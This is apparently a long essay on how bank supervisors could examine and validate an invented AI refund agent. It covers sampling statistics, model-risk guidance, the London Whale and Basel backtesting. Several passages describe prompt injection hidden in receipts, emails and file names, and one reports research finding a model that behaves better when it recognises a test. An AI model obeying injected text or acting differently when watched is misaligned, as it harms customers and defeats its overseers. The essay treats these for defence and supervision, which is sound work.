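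The examiner has to repeat each test because the agent can give different results from the same input. Fifty disputes, each run twenty times in its original form and twenty times in an altered form, would need 2,000 runs. That is a tenth of the agent's monthly work, but the runs can be done in parallel, and a simple program can count most of the results because the examiner has decided the correct answers in advance.

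Examiners would have to avoid taking over the bank's own testing. If they ran thousands of cases before every model change, the bank might come to treat their results as approval. It would be better for the bank's staff to run a limited number of the examiner's cases and compare the results with the bank's own tests. If the bank reported that 1% of decisions were wrong and the examiner's cases show 15%, the examiner should ask how the bank chose its tests. The rates may differ only because the examiner picked difficult cases, but the bank's validators should be able to explain the difference.

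### The exit meeting and the report

Near the end, the examiners meet the bank's managers and tell them what they expect to conclude. The managers can correct factual errors and sometimes produce a document the examiners missed. The agency then reviews the conclusions and sends the final report to the board of directors, who have to read it and make sure management responds.

When examiners raise a fault in an agent, a manager may reply that it was in a model the developer replaced last week, and may well be right. The examiners should therefore rerun the failed cases on the current version before the meeting, which might take an afternoon. They should also write the finding so that it remains useful after the next change. For example, "The bank did not test cancellation dates before it accepted a new model" will apply until the bank changes its procedure, while "The agent paid late hotel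 claims in April" may be obsolete by June.

### Periodic examinations and resident teams

Federal law has long required a full on-site examination of most US banks every twelve months, or every eighteen for smaller banks in good condition. A dedicated team of supervisors also monitors each of the largest banks all year, reading its internal reports, meeting its managers regularly and carrying out several narrower examinations.

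Periodic examinations don't suit the refund agent well. Between two annual visits, one version of the model could have a fault that affects thousands of customers, and the next version could no longer have it. A resident team that received weekly figures might see the refusal rate jump from 20% to 35% and ask about it within days.

In the July essay from the Systemic Risk Centre, Michael Hsu, who led the OCC until February 2025, calls examinations too labour-intensive and rigid for a fast-changing industry. He acknowledges that their strict structure is meant to make it hard to cut corners, but it also keeps supervisors from treating a small problem as small. Planning is also slow, because supervisors set priorities once a year and carry most of them over from the year before.

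Hsu would reserve full examinations for the more serious risks. Automated monitoring would handle checklist items, and supervisors would follow a middle group of issues continuously through the bank's own risk reports and internal audits. For the refund agent, software might check each day that total payments stayed below the bank's cap, and a supervisor might read the monthly figures on complaints and overruled decisions. A full examination could give several banks' agents the same altered disputes and compare the results, which would be much harder to do with the banks' human staff.

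This would probably be an improvement, but the bank compiles most of the figures supervisors receive between examinations. Somebody still has to read cases from time to time, because the figures will look fine every week if the bank does not count customers who give up after a refusal.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, according to Hsu, resident teams had a lot of freedom and applied different standards, and many believed their own bank was above average. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank later added committees and standard procedures, which made the teams more consistent but slower. A team that works with one bank's agent every day could similarly come to accept the agent's quirks, so it would help to have outsiders run some of the tests.

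Some US examinations are becoming less frequent. The Wisconsin Bankers Association's *November 2025 Compliance Journal* (2025) describes bankers asking whether examiners would look further back and dig deeper after recent OCC and FDIC announcements that could lengthen the time between examinations. Compliance Alliance's *Bank Risk Management and Audit* summarizes an interim final rule on an "expanded examination cycle", issued by late September 2026. Longer intervals may be reasonable for a small bank with a stable loan book, but they are harder to justify for the same bank's agent if its model changes every six weeks.

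### What examiners already ask about AI

Examinations are confidential, so the public learns what examiners ask mainly from unnamed sources. In a June 2026 Reuters report carried by The Standard, three sources said the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. One of them said AI now comes up in every examination. The examiners were gathering information in writing and in conversation, and were not yet telling banks what to do.

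By October the questions had widened. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three top US regulators were asking banks about advanced models. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

The table applies the main US questions from the two reports to the refund agent.

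| Examiners' question | What the refund agent's bank could show |
|---|---|
| Can the system reach or infer data beyond its limits? | Exported permissions, and tests that tempt the agent to look further |
| Can the bank shut it down, and who may do so? | A named person on every shift, and a record of the last drill |
| Do suppliers and their subcontractors meet the bank's standards? | A list of every company that handles the disputes, with the checks on each |
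| Can the bank leave a supplier after a security breach? | A tested plan for moving to another model or to staff |
| Does the bank use Chinese-developed technology? | The origin of the underlying model, whatever name the supplier sells it under |
| Can the bank control increasingly autonomous systems? | Limits that the payment system enforces, whatever the agent decides |

Even with limits on access, an agent can infer sensitive facts from the records it is allowed to read. The refund agent needs to read payment records, and from a run of pharmacy and clinic charges it could work out that a customer is seriously ill. It might then mention the illness in a letter or treat her claim differently. The permissions would still look correct, so the examiner would have to look for this behavior in the traces or test for it on a copy of the agent.

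A shutdown control, or "kill switch", is easier to check, because the examiner can ask to see it work. If the bank stopped the agent for ten hours, about 280 disputes would accumulate, and employees would need 70 hours to handle them at fifteen minutes each. If nobody is available to do that work, managers may hesitate to use the switch when they need it. The examiner should also check whether the switch cancels payments the agent has already ordered or only stops new ones.

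### The state examiners' playbook

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents the state agencies, announced its AI Supervisory Framework on September 16, 2026, seven weeks before the OCC published its own approach to examining AI. According to the press release distributed by Targeted News Service, the framework is meant to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies. A payment company with an agent like the refund agent could therefore face similar questions, even without a federal bank supervisor.

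The framework is a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so the framework could reach far more banks than the OCC's, though most state-supervised banks are small. It also covers generative AI, which SR 26-2 leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

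A common list of questions should help an examiner who has never seen an agent before, and it makes banks' answers easier to compare. A small bank may struggle to provide the documents, because it is likely to buy its agent ready-made and may never have seen the full instructions. Publishing the list also lets banks prepare, which is mostly good, because a bank that gathers the documents in advance may discover its own gaps. But a rehearsed answer reveals less than an unprepared one, and a bank can't rehearse for a random sample of its own cases. Hsu also lists reliance on checklists among the results of supervisors' fear of making mistakes.

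Federal procedures may take longer. Meghji, a commentator who has worked inside a federal banking agency, expects a consultation report from Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, to become a final report, then joint guidance from the agencies, then examination procedures. Meghji thinks examiners will be working from the document in 2027. The refund agent's model would change several times before then, so any procedure tied to what a particular model can do would probably be out of date by the time it was issued.

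### Harker's case for the existing tools

In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, accepts that recent federal guidance stopped short of setting rules for banks' AI. But he argues that supervisors already have much of what they need, including some tools examiners can use now to make sure these systems operate safely. Harker is an engineer by background (Skinner, *One Fed's view of how AI will impact finance*, 2024), which gives him some technical authority on the subject.

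The refund agent example mostly supports his argument about method. Without a new law, examiners can already demand the agent's permissions, question the people responsible for it, watch it work and read its cases. Two of the obvious objections are also weaker than they look. Although the agent cannot reliably explain its decisions, examiners can learn more by altering a claim and watching the result than they usually could by asking an employee. And although the agent may decide the same case differently each time, the examiner can run each case twenty times and treat the spread of results as a finding. An agent that pays a claim on Monday and refuses the same claim on Tuesday is treating customers unequally, even if either decision would be defensible alone.

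A more serious objection is that the model may be gone by the time of the examination. A bank still has last year's loan files, but a model version that has since been withdrawn may no longer be available. The bank would need a contract that keeps old versions available for some months, or supervisors would need a way to require this of developers. Supervisors' existing powers over the bank can help secure the contract, at least if the bank has enough bargaining power to get one.

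Staffing is the other difficulty, because examiners who know lending well may never have read a trace or written a test case. Sources in the June report that The Standard carried said AI is moving much faster than regulators usually learn and make rules. A small specialist team could prepare test cases for many banks while ordinary examiners asked who owns the agent and who reads the complaints, so not every examiner would have to become an engineer. CSBS says it has an AI advisory group with members from universities, industry and nonprofit organisations, but advisers cannot spend six weeks in a bank reading traces.

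Harker is therefore right that examiners can start now, and the lack of special rules doesn't justify waiting. His claim is less convincing if it means that the tools are enough to ensure an agent is safe. They were never enough to ensure that loans were safe, and an agent, unlike a loan, can change during the examination.

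## Checking the design before use: model validation

An examiner who reads cases learns what an agent has already done. Banks are also supposed to look for faults in a model before they rely on it, which they call validation. Validators assess whether a model is sound, performs as expected and stays within its limits. US supervisors built their approach to models around validation, but excluded AI agents from it in April 2026. Much of validation still works on an agent, though it works better on the system the bank builds around the model than on the model itself.

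### What supervisors asked for in 2011

The OCC issued guidance on credit scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in general in 2000. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7, which extended the earlier advice to how banks develop, use and govern models. The FDIC adopted it in 2017.

According to the two agencies, model risk arises mainly because a model contains errors or because people misuse a model that works. For example, a bank could get misleading results if it applied an accurate model of mortgage defaults to car loans.

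A bank was supposed to begin with a clear statement of the model's purpose, justify the design, check the data and test the result. People with no stake in the outcome would then generally validate it. Validation had three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators ask whether the design makes sense. If a credit model uses an applicant's income and debts, they look for evidence that these predict default and check that the model uses them sensibly.
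- **Ongoing monitoring.** They check that the bank is using the model as intended, and that changes in its products, customers or markets have not made the model unsuitable.
- **Outcomes analysis.** They compare the model's output with what later happened, such as predicted defaults with actual ones.

The agencies wanted banks to review every model at least once a year. They made boards and senior managers responsible for the whole arrangement, and asked for records detailed enough for someone new to a model to understand how it operates.

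The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. The agencies wrote that this depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the model quickly has the wrong incentive, and one whose objections managers can ignore has no influence.

### The London Whale

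In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7, JPMorgan Chase began using a new model that failed on most of these points. Traders in its London office held such large positions in credit derivatives (contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default) that the press called their trades the "London Whale". Their portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

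The new model calculated value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose in a day. At the 95% level, a bank expects to lose more than this amount on about five trading days in a hundred. An OCC examiner told the subcommittee that JPMorgan Chase averaged the losses on the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days, or one day in eight. If daily results follow a bell curve, this average is almost exactly the 95% value at risk.

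In January the traders' positions pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit of $125 million for four days. The bank raised the limit to $140 million instead of telling them to reduce the positions. The increase was to last until the end of the month, when the bank expected to have a new model ready. The risk in the traders' division for January 27 was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one. The bank approved the new model on January 30.

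The model's designer was a mathematician who had never built a value-at-risk model. He worked with the traders and reported to one of their managers, and he told the subcommittee that he had felt rushed. That manager emailed him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation", according to the bank's own investigation, which Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes. The bank's review group found problems and asked for plans to fix them, but nobody set deadlines, and the bank never completed the plans.

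The bank would normally have run the old and new models side by side for several months, but this time it did only limited testing. The designer had written that his method would generally produce higher figures, yet the subcommittee found no sign that the reviewers asked why the new figure was so much lower.

Part of the answer was in the spreadsheets that ran the model. Someone had to copy data into them by hand, and the bank's investigators found a formula that divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 1.00% to 1.10%, the correct formula would give a change of about 9.5%, but the faulty one would give about 4.8%. The investigators thought this error had probably halved the volatility the model measured.

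The bank also left the division's own limit at $95 million, despite a recommendation to lower it to $70 million when the model changed. The traders therefore had room to take more risk. The face value of their portfolio, after offsetting positions, rose from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. On April 6 the new model showed a value at risk of $68 million, while the old one would have shown $192 million. The bank went back to the old model in May.

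A different risk model had produced a much better warning. At the end of February, it estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a very bad year. A risk manager in the division called the figure "garbage". Plenty of people at the bank were willing to challenge models, but they challenged the one whose estimate they disliked.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that supervisors investigate models that substantially lower a bank's measured risk. This would be a good habit for an agent's examiner too. If a new version of the refund agent's model cuts the share of disputes the agent passes to employees from 20% to 10%, the bank saves 500 hours a month, at fifteen minutes a case. The agent may have become better at difficult disputes, or it may have stopped identifying them as difficult. Validators should find out which before the bank reassigns the employees.

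### When supervisors inspect the models themselves

JPMorgan Chase had sent the OCC copies of its emails about the new model, but the OCC asked no questions. The bank did not need the agency's approval for a value-at-risk model that it used only to manage its own risk. After the losses, OCC examiners reviewed the bank's management of these models and concluded that it was unsafe and unsound.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has shown that supervisors can examine many banks' models without waiting for a loss. Large banks in the euro area may use their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets, the total on which their capital requirements depend, so they have a reason to prefer models that make their assets look safe. In 2016 the ECB began a Targeted Review of Internal Models to check whether banks' models followed the rules and whether differences between their results reflected real differences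 in risk.

The ECB's teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, according to its *TRIM project report*. The investigations covered models of credit risk, market risk and the risk that a trading partner fails to pay. The ECB (2021) reported more than 5,000 findings for banks to fix, an average of at least 25 per investigation. The consultancy Zanders' *Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM)* puts the number of deficiencies at over 5,800. The ECB estimated that about a third of its findings had a material effect on banks' capital requirements, governance or risk control. In nearly every investigation of a credit risk model, its teams found serious weaknesses in how the bank estimated what it would lose if a borrower defaulted.

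The review raised banks' risk-weighted assets by €275 billion over three years. At the basic international minimum of 8%, that would require €22 billion more capital. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *ECB’s models review heaped €275bn of extra RWAs on banks* that the banks' main capital ratio fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points. The effects varied widely. Risk.net's *ECB’s Trim found 900 flaws with 31 banks’ market risk models* reports that the 900 problems in market risk models added only €11 billion to risk-weighted assets, although the ECB rated more than a quarter of them as highly severe.

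The banks and their supervisors had already approved these models, so the results are strong evidence that reading a bank's own validation reports is not enough, and that supervisors can recruit and organise people to do more.

It is less clear that supervisors could do the same for agents. The ECB's review took about five years, and the refund agent's model would change more than forty times in that period. The ECB also had detailed rules to check each model against, and the banks could generally explain how their models worked. Supervisors have few such rules for agents, and the bank may know little about how an agent's model was built. A review of agents would have to focus on how banks test and control them, and give each team weeks instead of years.

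### What changed in April 2026

The US agencies had begun to relax their approach to validation before they replaced SR 11-7. In a bulletin, the OCC (2025) told community banks that they did not have to validate models every year, and that it would not criticise a bank solely for how often it validated them if the frequency it chose was reasonable.

SR 26-2, which the agencies issued on April 17, 2026, went further. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models. They narrowed the definition of a model to a "complex" quantitative method and expressly excluded simple arithmetic. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell calls the guidance a more flexible, principles-based approach.

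The agencies kept the three parts of validation and the idea of effective challenge, but dropped the yearly review. How often a bank validates a model now depends on factors such as the model's purpose and how often it changes. Validation should generally come before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start earlier if it takes precautions, such as limiting the model's use. In 2011 the agencies stressed that validators should generally be separate from the people who build and use a model. They now say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises its risk staff, but they still want challengers to be independent enough to stay objective.

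SR 26-2 is also explicitly not enforceable, and the agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner therefore cannot fault a bank just for skipping a step in the guidance, but has to show that skipping it led to one of these outcomes. This is harder to show before anything has gone wrong, which is when validation is supposed to help.

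Another footnote, the third, excludes generative and agentic AI. The principles still apply to other AI, such as a conventional fraud-scoring model. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. It is unclear whether they have. By late September, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026), the agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction.

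Even a prompt request for information would not have given banks guidance on validating an agent, because such requests only collect opinions. The OCC's November framework for examiners is more immediately useful because it suggests that uses with serious consequences may warrant more independent validation.

### Why "quantitative estimates" is a poor fit

Agents did not fit the 2011 definition of a model well either, because it, like the 2026 definition, required quantitative estimates. It allowed the inputs to be words or expert opinions, as long as the output was a number.

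The refund agent produces a payment, a refusal or a letter. Its underlying language model draws each fragment of text from a set of probabilities, but nobody at the bank uses those probabilities to make a decision, and checking them would not show whether the hotel guest should get her $180 back. A lawyer could still argue that the probabilities are quantitative estimates and that the agent therefore counts as a model.

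The definition matters because the usual validation methods need an estimate to check. If a credit model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default and 4% do, validators can see that the prediction was too low and by how much. But the refund agent can go wrong without any error in an estimate. It can reach the correct decision in an unacceptable way, such as by opening another customer's records, or it can make the right payment twice.

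A bank could also validate the wrong part of the system. Suppose the refund agent consults a conventional model that scores each claim for fraud from 0 to 100. SR 26-2 covers the scoring model but not the agent that decides what to do with the score. Validators can measure how well the model separates honest claims from dishonest ones, but the model would still pass validation if the agent ignored every score above 90.

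The exclusion of agents took away less than some critics may think, because a bank could already have argued under SR 11-7 that its agent was not a model, although the agencies also wanted a rigorous control process for methods that were not models. SR 26-2 at least ends that argument, but the agencies have not told banks what controls would be adequate for an agent.

### The British approach

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) defined models more broadly in its 2023 supervisory statement *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), which took effect in May 2024. Its definition still begins with a quantitative method but allows qualitative output.

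| | US: SR 26-2 | UK: SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | Those with permission to use their own models to calculate capital |
| Output of a model | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative output |
| Generative and agentic AI | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Software that follows fixed rules | Excluded if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it | Banks should consider similar controls where it matters enough |
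| Responsibility | People the bank names for each main activity | A senior manager answers for the whole framework |
| Repeat validation | Depends on the model and how it changes | Regular, and more demanding for models that matter more |

A British bank would struggle to argue that the refund agent is not a model. A named senior manager would be accountable for the framework that covers it, and independent validators would have to review it. This seems better than the American exclusion, because the validators' job is to find faults. But SS1/23 predates most banks' use of agents, and the PRA wrote it mainly for conventional models. It requires validators to review the agent but doesn't explain how to judge one that sends money.

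### What validators can review in the refund agent

Conceptual soundness is the most useful idea to carry over to AI agents. In a credit model, the design is mostly the choice of variables and the mathematics that connects them. The refund agent's design also includes everything the bank has built around the language model, and validators can review most of that before the agent handles any disputes.

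Validators can start with the agent's statement of purpose. "Reach the decision that the bank's dispute rules require" gives them something to test. "Resolve disputes quickly" would be a poor statement of purpose, because an agent can resolve any dispute quickly by refusing it.

Validators should read the agent's instructions as closely as they would a contract. The instructions might require the agent to refund a customer who shows proof of cancellation, but also to wait for the hotel's reply. If the hotel never replies, the agent has to choose which instruction to follow, and it may not choose consistently. Validators can find many such conflicts just by reading, then ask the disputes department which instruction should prevail.

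Validators should next check where each limit operates. The bank can write "never refund more than $500" in the agent's instructions, or it can program the payment system to reject anything larger. The agent will usually follow the written instruction, but a clever message might persuade it not to. Such a message would not affect the programmed limit, because the payment system does not read messages. Validators should treat the written limit as guidance and count only the programmed one as a control. The program should also add up payments for the same dispute, so the agent cannot avoid the limit by splitting a refund.

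The agent's tools need a similar review. If the agent requests a refund from the payment system and gets no answer within ten seconds, it may send the request again. If the first request was only slow, the customer will receive two refunds. Programmers can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number and making the payment system reject repeats. This is ordinary software engineering, but a validator who knows only statistics could easily fail to check for it.

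To test whether an agent resists hostile text, validators can hide instructions in receipts, emails and the names of attached files, and see whether the agent obeys. They can also write the instructions in other languages or split an instruction across several messages. But a failed attack only shows that one wording didn't work, so validators should also assume that some attack will succeed, and work out what the agent's design would then let the attacker obtain.

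The bank might, for example, split the agent into two parts. One part reads the customer's messages and attachments, but can only fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the cancellation date and the amount. The other part decides the claim using the form and the bank's own payment records, without access to the customer's text. A hidden instruction could still put a false date on the form, so the bank might lose $180 on that claim. But it could not easily make the agent send $500 to a stranger, because the form has no field for that. With this design, the agent may miss important information that does not fit the form, such as the customer's explanation that she cancelled by telephone because she was in hospital.

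### What they cannot review

Nobody has a theory of why a large language model answers as it does, so validators have none to review. The designer of a credit model can explain why it includes income, but a language model's billions of numerical settings came from training, not from a designer choosing each one. If the agent accepts one customer's cancellation email as genuine but not another's, neither the bank nor the developer can dependably explain why.

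Interpretability research looks for such answers by studying what happens inside a model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, traces some of the internal steps by which one of the company's models answered particular prompts. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of steps estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

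In 2025, Anthropic also used interpretability to check its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Its researchers found internal activity linked to recognising that a situation was a test. When they suppressed this activity, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. An agent might therefore handle invented disputes more carefully than real ones, and testing it only on invented disputes would not reveal this.

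This kind of research might show that a customer's angry tone affects a decision, or help detect that the model is acting on an instruction hidden in a receipt. But by late 2026, nobody had used it to fully explain why a large model makes its decisions, or to prove that the model will not make a certain mistake. Most of it also requires access to the model's internal workings, which the developer has but the bank usually does not.

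Validation can still go ahead without a theory. In SR 26-2, the agencies accept that, for the models it covers, interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating a theory. The refund agent's validators could run 1,000 old disputes through the agent and through a second agent that uses another company's model. If the two disagree on 60, employees can study those in 15 hours, while studying all 1,000 would take 250. Both agents may make the same mistake, especially if they follow the same badly written instructions, so the validators should also read some of the cases on which the agents agree.

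### Who can challenge the agent

Effective challenge depends more on people than on methods, so most of it carries over to an agent. But the competence it requires is harder to find in one person, because it covers how language models fail, the legal rules on disputed payments, and the payment system itself. An engineer may not know that a refusal came too late to be lawful, and a compliance officer may not realise that a receipt can contain instructions. It makes more sense for the bank to form a small team than to look for one person who knows all three.

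The team also needs to be independent of the disputes department, which may have promised savings that depend on the agent. The London Whale is a reason to check who reports to whom, as well as who signed the approval. A bank might also use another AI system to look for faults, and this could be cheap and thorough. But if that system runs on the same model as the refund agent, it may overlook the same things. It also can't refuse to sign an approval and accept the consequences, so a person still has to make that decision.

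Influence is the easiest part for an examiner to test. The examiner can ask when the validators last delayed a new version, lowered a limit or made the department rewrite the agent's instructions, and ask for the records. If the validators have approved all nine versions in a year without changes, the agent may be excellent, but more likely nobody listens to them. The examiner should also look for conditions with no deadline, like those JPMorgan Chase's reviewers attached to the value-at-risk model.

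### When a change calls for fresh validation

A yearly review would be too slow for the refund agent, but fully validating all eight or nine versions a year would be expensive. If each validation took 400 hours, the bank would need nearly 3,500 hours a year, or about two people working full time on one agent. If each took six weeks, the validators would finish just as the next version arrived.

The bank therefore needs to decide in advance which changes require which checks. The version of the model is only one of the things that can change. A new sentence in the instructions could affect more decisions than a new model does, and it may come from an employee who does not think of it as a change to a model at all. A reasonable set of triggers for the invented refund agent might be:

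| Change | Check before use |
|---|---|
| New version of the underlying model | Rerun a standard set of disputes and attacks; validate in full if results move beyond a set margin |
| New wording in the instructions | Read the whole text for conflicts, then rerun the standard set |
| New tool or permission | Review the worst action now possible and test new attacks |
| Refund limit rises from $500 to $1,000 | Test disputes between the two amounts and reconsider the agent's rank |
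| New kind of work, such as loan complaints | Validate in full, because this is a new use |
| A large improvement that nobody can explain | Hold the change until someone finds the cause |

Suppose the bank fully validates a new version of the agent only if its refusal rate is more than two percentage points higher than the previous version's. Eight versions could each add two points and take the rate from 20% to 36% without triggering a full validation. The bank can prevent this by comparing each new version with the last fully validated one as well as with the previous one. It should also set a date for the next full validation in case nothing triggers one sooner.

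Sometimes the bank will have to switch versions before it has finished testing the new one, because the developer may withdraw the old one at short notice, perhaps over a security flaw. SR 26-2's allowance for urgent needs does not formally cover agents, but the same precaution makes sense. The bank could lower the refund limit to $50 and have employees approve refusals until the tests are complete. An examiner could then check that someone decided when to restore the old limit, and on what evidence.

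## Comparing results with outcomes: how many cases are enough

A bank that lowers its agent's refund limit after a sudden model change needs evidence before it raises the limit again. The most direct evidence is how the agent's decisions turn out. Examining this is called outcomes analysis, and it is the third part of validation. One form, back-testing, compares a model's past estimates with what happened. The Federal Reserve applies outcomes analysis to models a bank buys as well as to those it builds. Supervisors have used one simple back-test since the 1990s, and its arithmetic shows that a small number of good results can prove little.

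### The Basel traffic light

Some large banks use their own models to work out how much capital they need against trading losses. Each day the model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, set out a test of these estimates in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The bank looks back over 250 trading days, about a year, and counts the "exceptions", the days when it lost more than the model estimated. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. Up to four exceptions put a model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

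These boundaries come from the binomial distribution. If every day has a 1% chance of an exception, and one day's result does not affect another's, the chance of exactly k exceptions is:

C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The chance of no exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. The chance of four or fewer is 89.2%, so an accurate model leaves the green zone by chance in about 11% of years. The committee started the yellow zone at the smallest number of exceptions for which the chance of that many or fewer reaches 95%, and the red zone where that chance reaches 99.99%.

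The same formula gives the results for worse models. The probabilities in the table come from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which contains the current version of the test. The term there for the yellow zone is "amber".

| True rate of exceptions | Chance of green | Chance of yellow | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
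| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model whose true exception rate is twice what it should be still lands in the green zone 44% of the time. The committee chose three zones because no single cut-off works well. If supervisors rejected models with seven or more exceptions, they would wrongly reject only 1.4% of accurate models, but they would accept 37.5% of models with a true exception rate of 3%. In the yellow zone, the bank has to show that its model is sound. In the red zone, supervisors presume the model is unsound, and the multiplier used to set the bank's capital requirement rises by a third.

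Supervisors are also meant to look beyond the number of exceptions. The Basel Committee wants banks to explain each one, since a programming mistake is more serious than an unlucky day, and a loss far above the estimate is more worrying than one just above it. Banks now run the test both on their actual profits and losses and on what these would have been if the bank had left its positions unchanged, partly because fee income can hide a faulty model. Similarly, the bank in the invented refund example should record both the agent's own results and the final results, because the final results will look better if employees correct some of the agent's decisions before any money moves.

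### From trading days to refund decisions

If the bank reports that 1% of the agent's decisions are wrong, an examiner could check 250 decisions and use the same zones. But an agent that was wrong 2% of the time, which would mean 400 wrong decisions a month instead of 200, would have a 44% chance of a green result. Checking 2,500 decisions, with the zones redrawn by the same method, would cut that chance to less than 1%, but at fifteen minutes a case it would take 625 hours instead of 63. Checking takes this long because someone has to work out what the right decision on each dispute would have been, whereas a trading desk learns its profit or loss every evening.

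Often the examiner will find no errors at all. If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance that n independent cases are all correct is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 60 clean files, the upper limit is 4.9%, or about 970 wrong decisions a month. An agent with that error rate would still pass a check of 60 files one time in twenty. The limit is not an estimate of how many mistakes the agent is likely to make.

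| Cases checked, all correct | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Wrong decisions a month at that rate | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | About 970 | 15 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 200 | 75 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 20 | 750 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 2 | 7,500 hours |

The last row requires about 30,000 cases without an error, but each version of the refund agent's model handles only about 28,000 disputes. The agent could therefore never meet the requirement in the last row, even if employees checked everything it did. A single error would raise the number of cases needed to about 47,000. When a supplier advertises an agent as 99.99% accurate, an examiner should ask how many cases the figure is based on and who decided the correct answers.

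### When the cases are alike

These calculations assume the cases are independent, but disputes often come in groups. A hundred guests might dispute charges from the same hotel. If the agent misreads the hotel's cancellation policy, it will probably get most of their cases wrong. If it reads the policy correctly for the first guest, the other 99 correct decisions add little evidence.

A standard formula adjusts for this:

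Effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of cases, m is the number in each group, and r is the correlation within a group. The correlation is 0 if cases in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always have the same result. With 30,000 cases in groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, which leaves about 5,000 effective cases. If all 30,000 cases were correct, the upper limit would be about 6 errors in 10,000, instead of the 1 in 10,000 for independent cases.

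For very rare errors, the formula is only a rough guide. A sample without errors contains no mistakes to compare, so the examiner has to estimate r from earlier mistakes or from a similar agent. Spreading the sample more widely is an easier way to reduce the problem. If the 30,000 cases came in groups of ten, there would be about 20,700 effective cases.

Repeating tests on the same cases reduces the effective sample size even more. If an examiner runs 50 disputes 40 times each and the correlation between results for the same dispute is 0.5, the 2,000 runs provide less information than 100 independent cases. They still help the examiner check whether the agent is consistent, but they provide little evidence about disputes unlike those 50.

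The Basel Committee makes a similar allowance for banks. A sudden change in markets can cause many exceptions, and in extraordinary circumstances supervisors may treat these more leniently than the same number of separate failures. An examiner should be slower to make this allowance for the refund agent, because a hundred wrong refusals with one cause still harm a hundred customers, even though they may be little more than one piece of evidence about the agent.

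### What a clean record leaves out

The bank never learns how some decisions turned out. Suppose the agent refuses 4,000 disputes a month and 200 of the refusals are wrong. If only a quarter of those customers complain, and the bank counts errors by counting complaints, it will find 50 and report an error rate of 0.25% when the true rate is at least 1%. Lenders similarly do not find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Wrong refunds can be just as hard to detect, since a customer who got money by fraud has no reason to mention it. The bank can find some of the wrong refusals by having employees decide a random sample of refusals again, whether or not the customer complained.

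Other outcomes arrive too late to assess a version of the agent while it is still in use. If wrongly refused customers take up to two months to complain, the bank will not have all the complaints about one version until the developer has replaced both that version and the next.

An error rate also counts all errors equally. In a preliminary paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee adapt the way banks calculate expected loan losses. They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the harm spreads. Suppose the refund agent makes 200 ordinary mistakes a month at an average cost of $100 each, or $20,000 in total. Suppose also that one message in 100,000 contains wording that makes the agent pay any claim, and that fraudsters copy it 4,000 times at $500 each before anyone notices. This would cost $2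 million about once every five months, or $400,000 a month on average. Yet a sample of 30,000 ordinary disputes would have a 74% chance of containing no such message.

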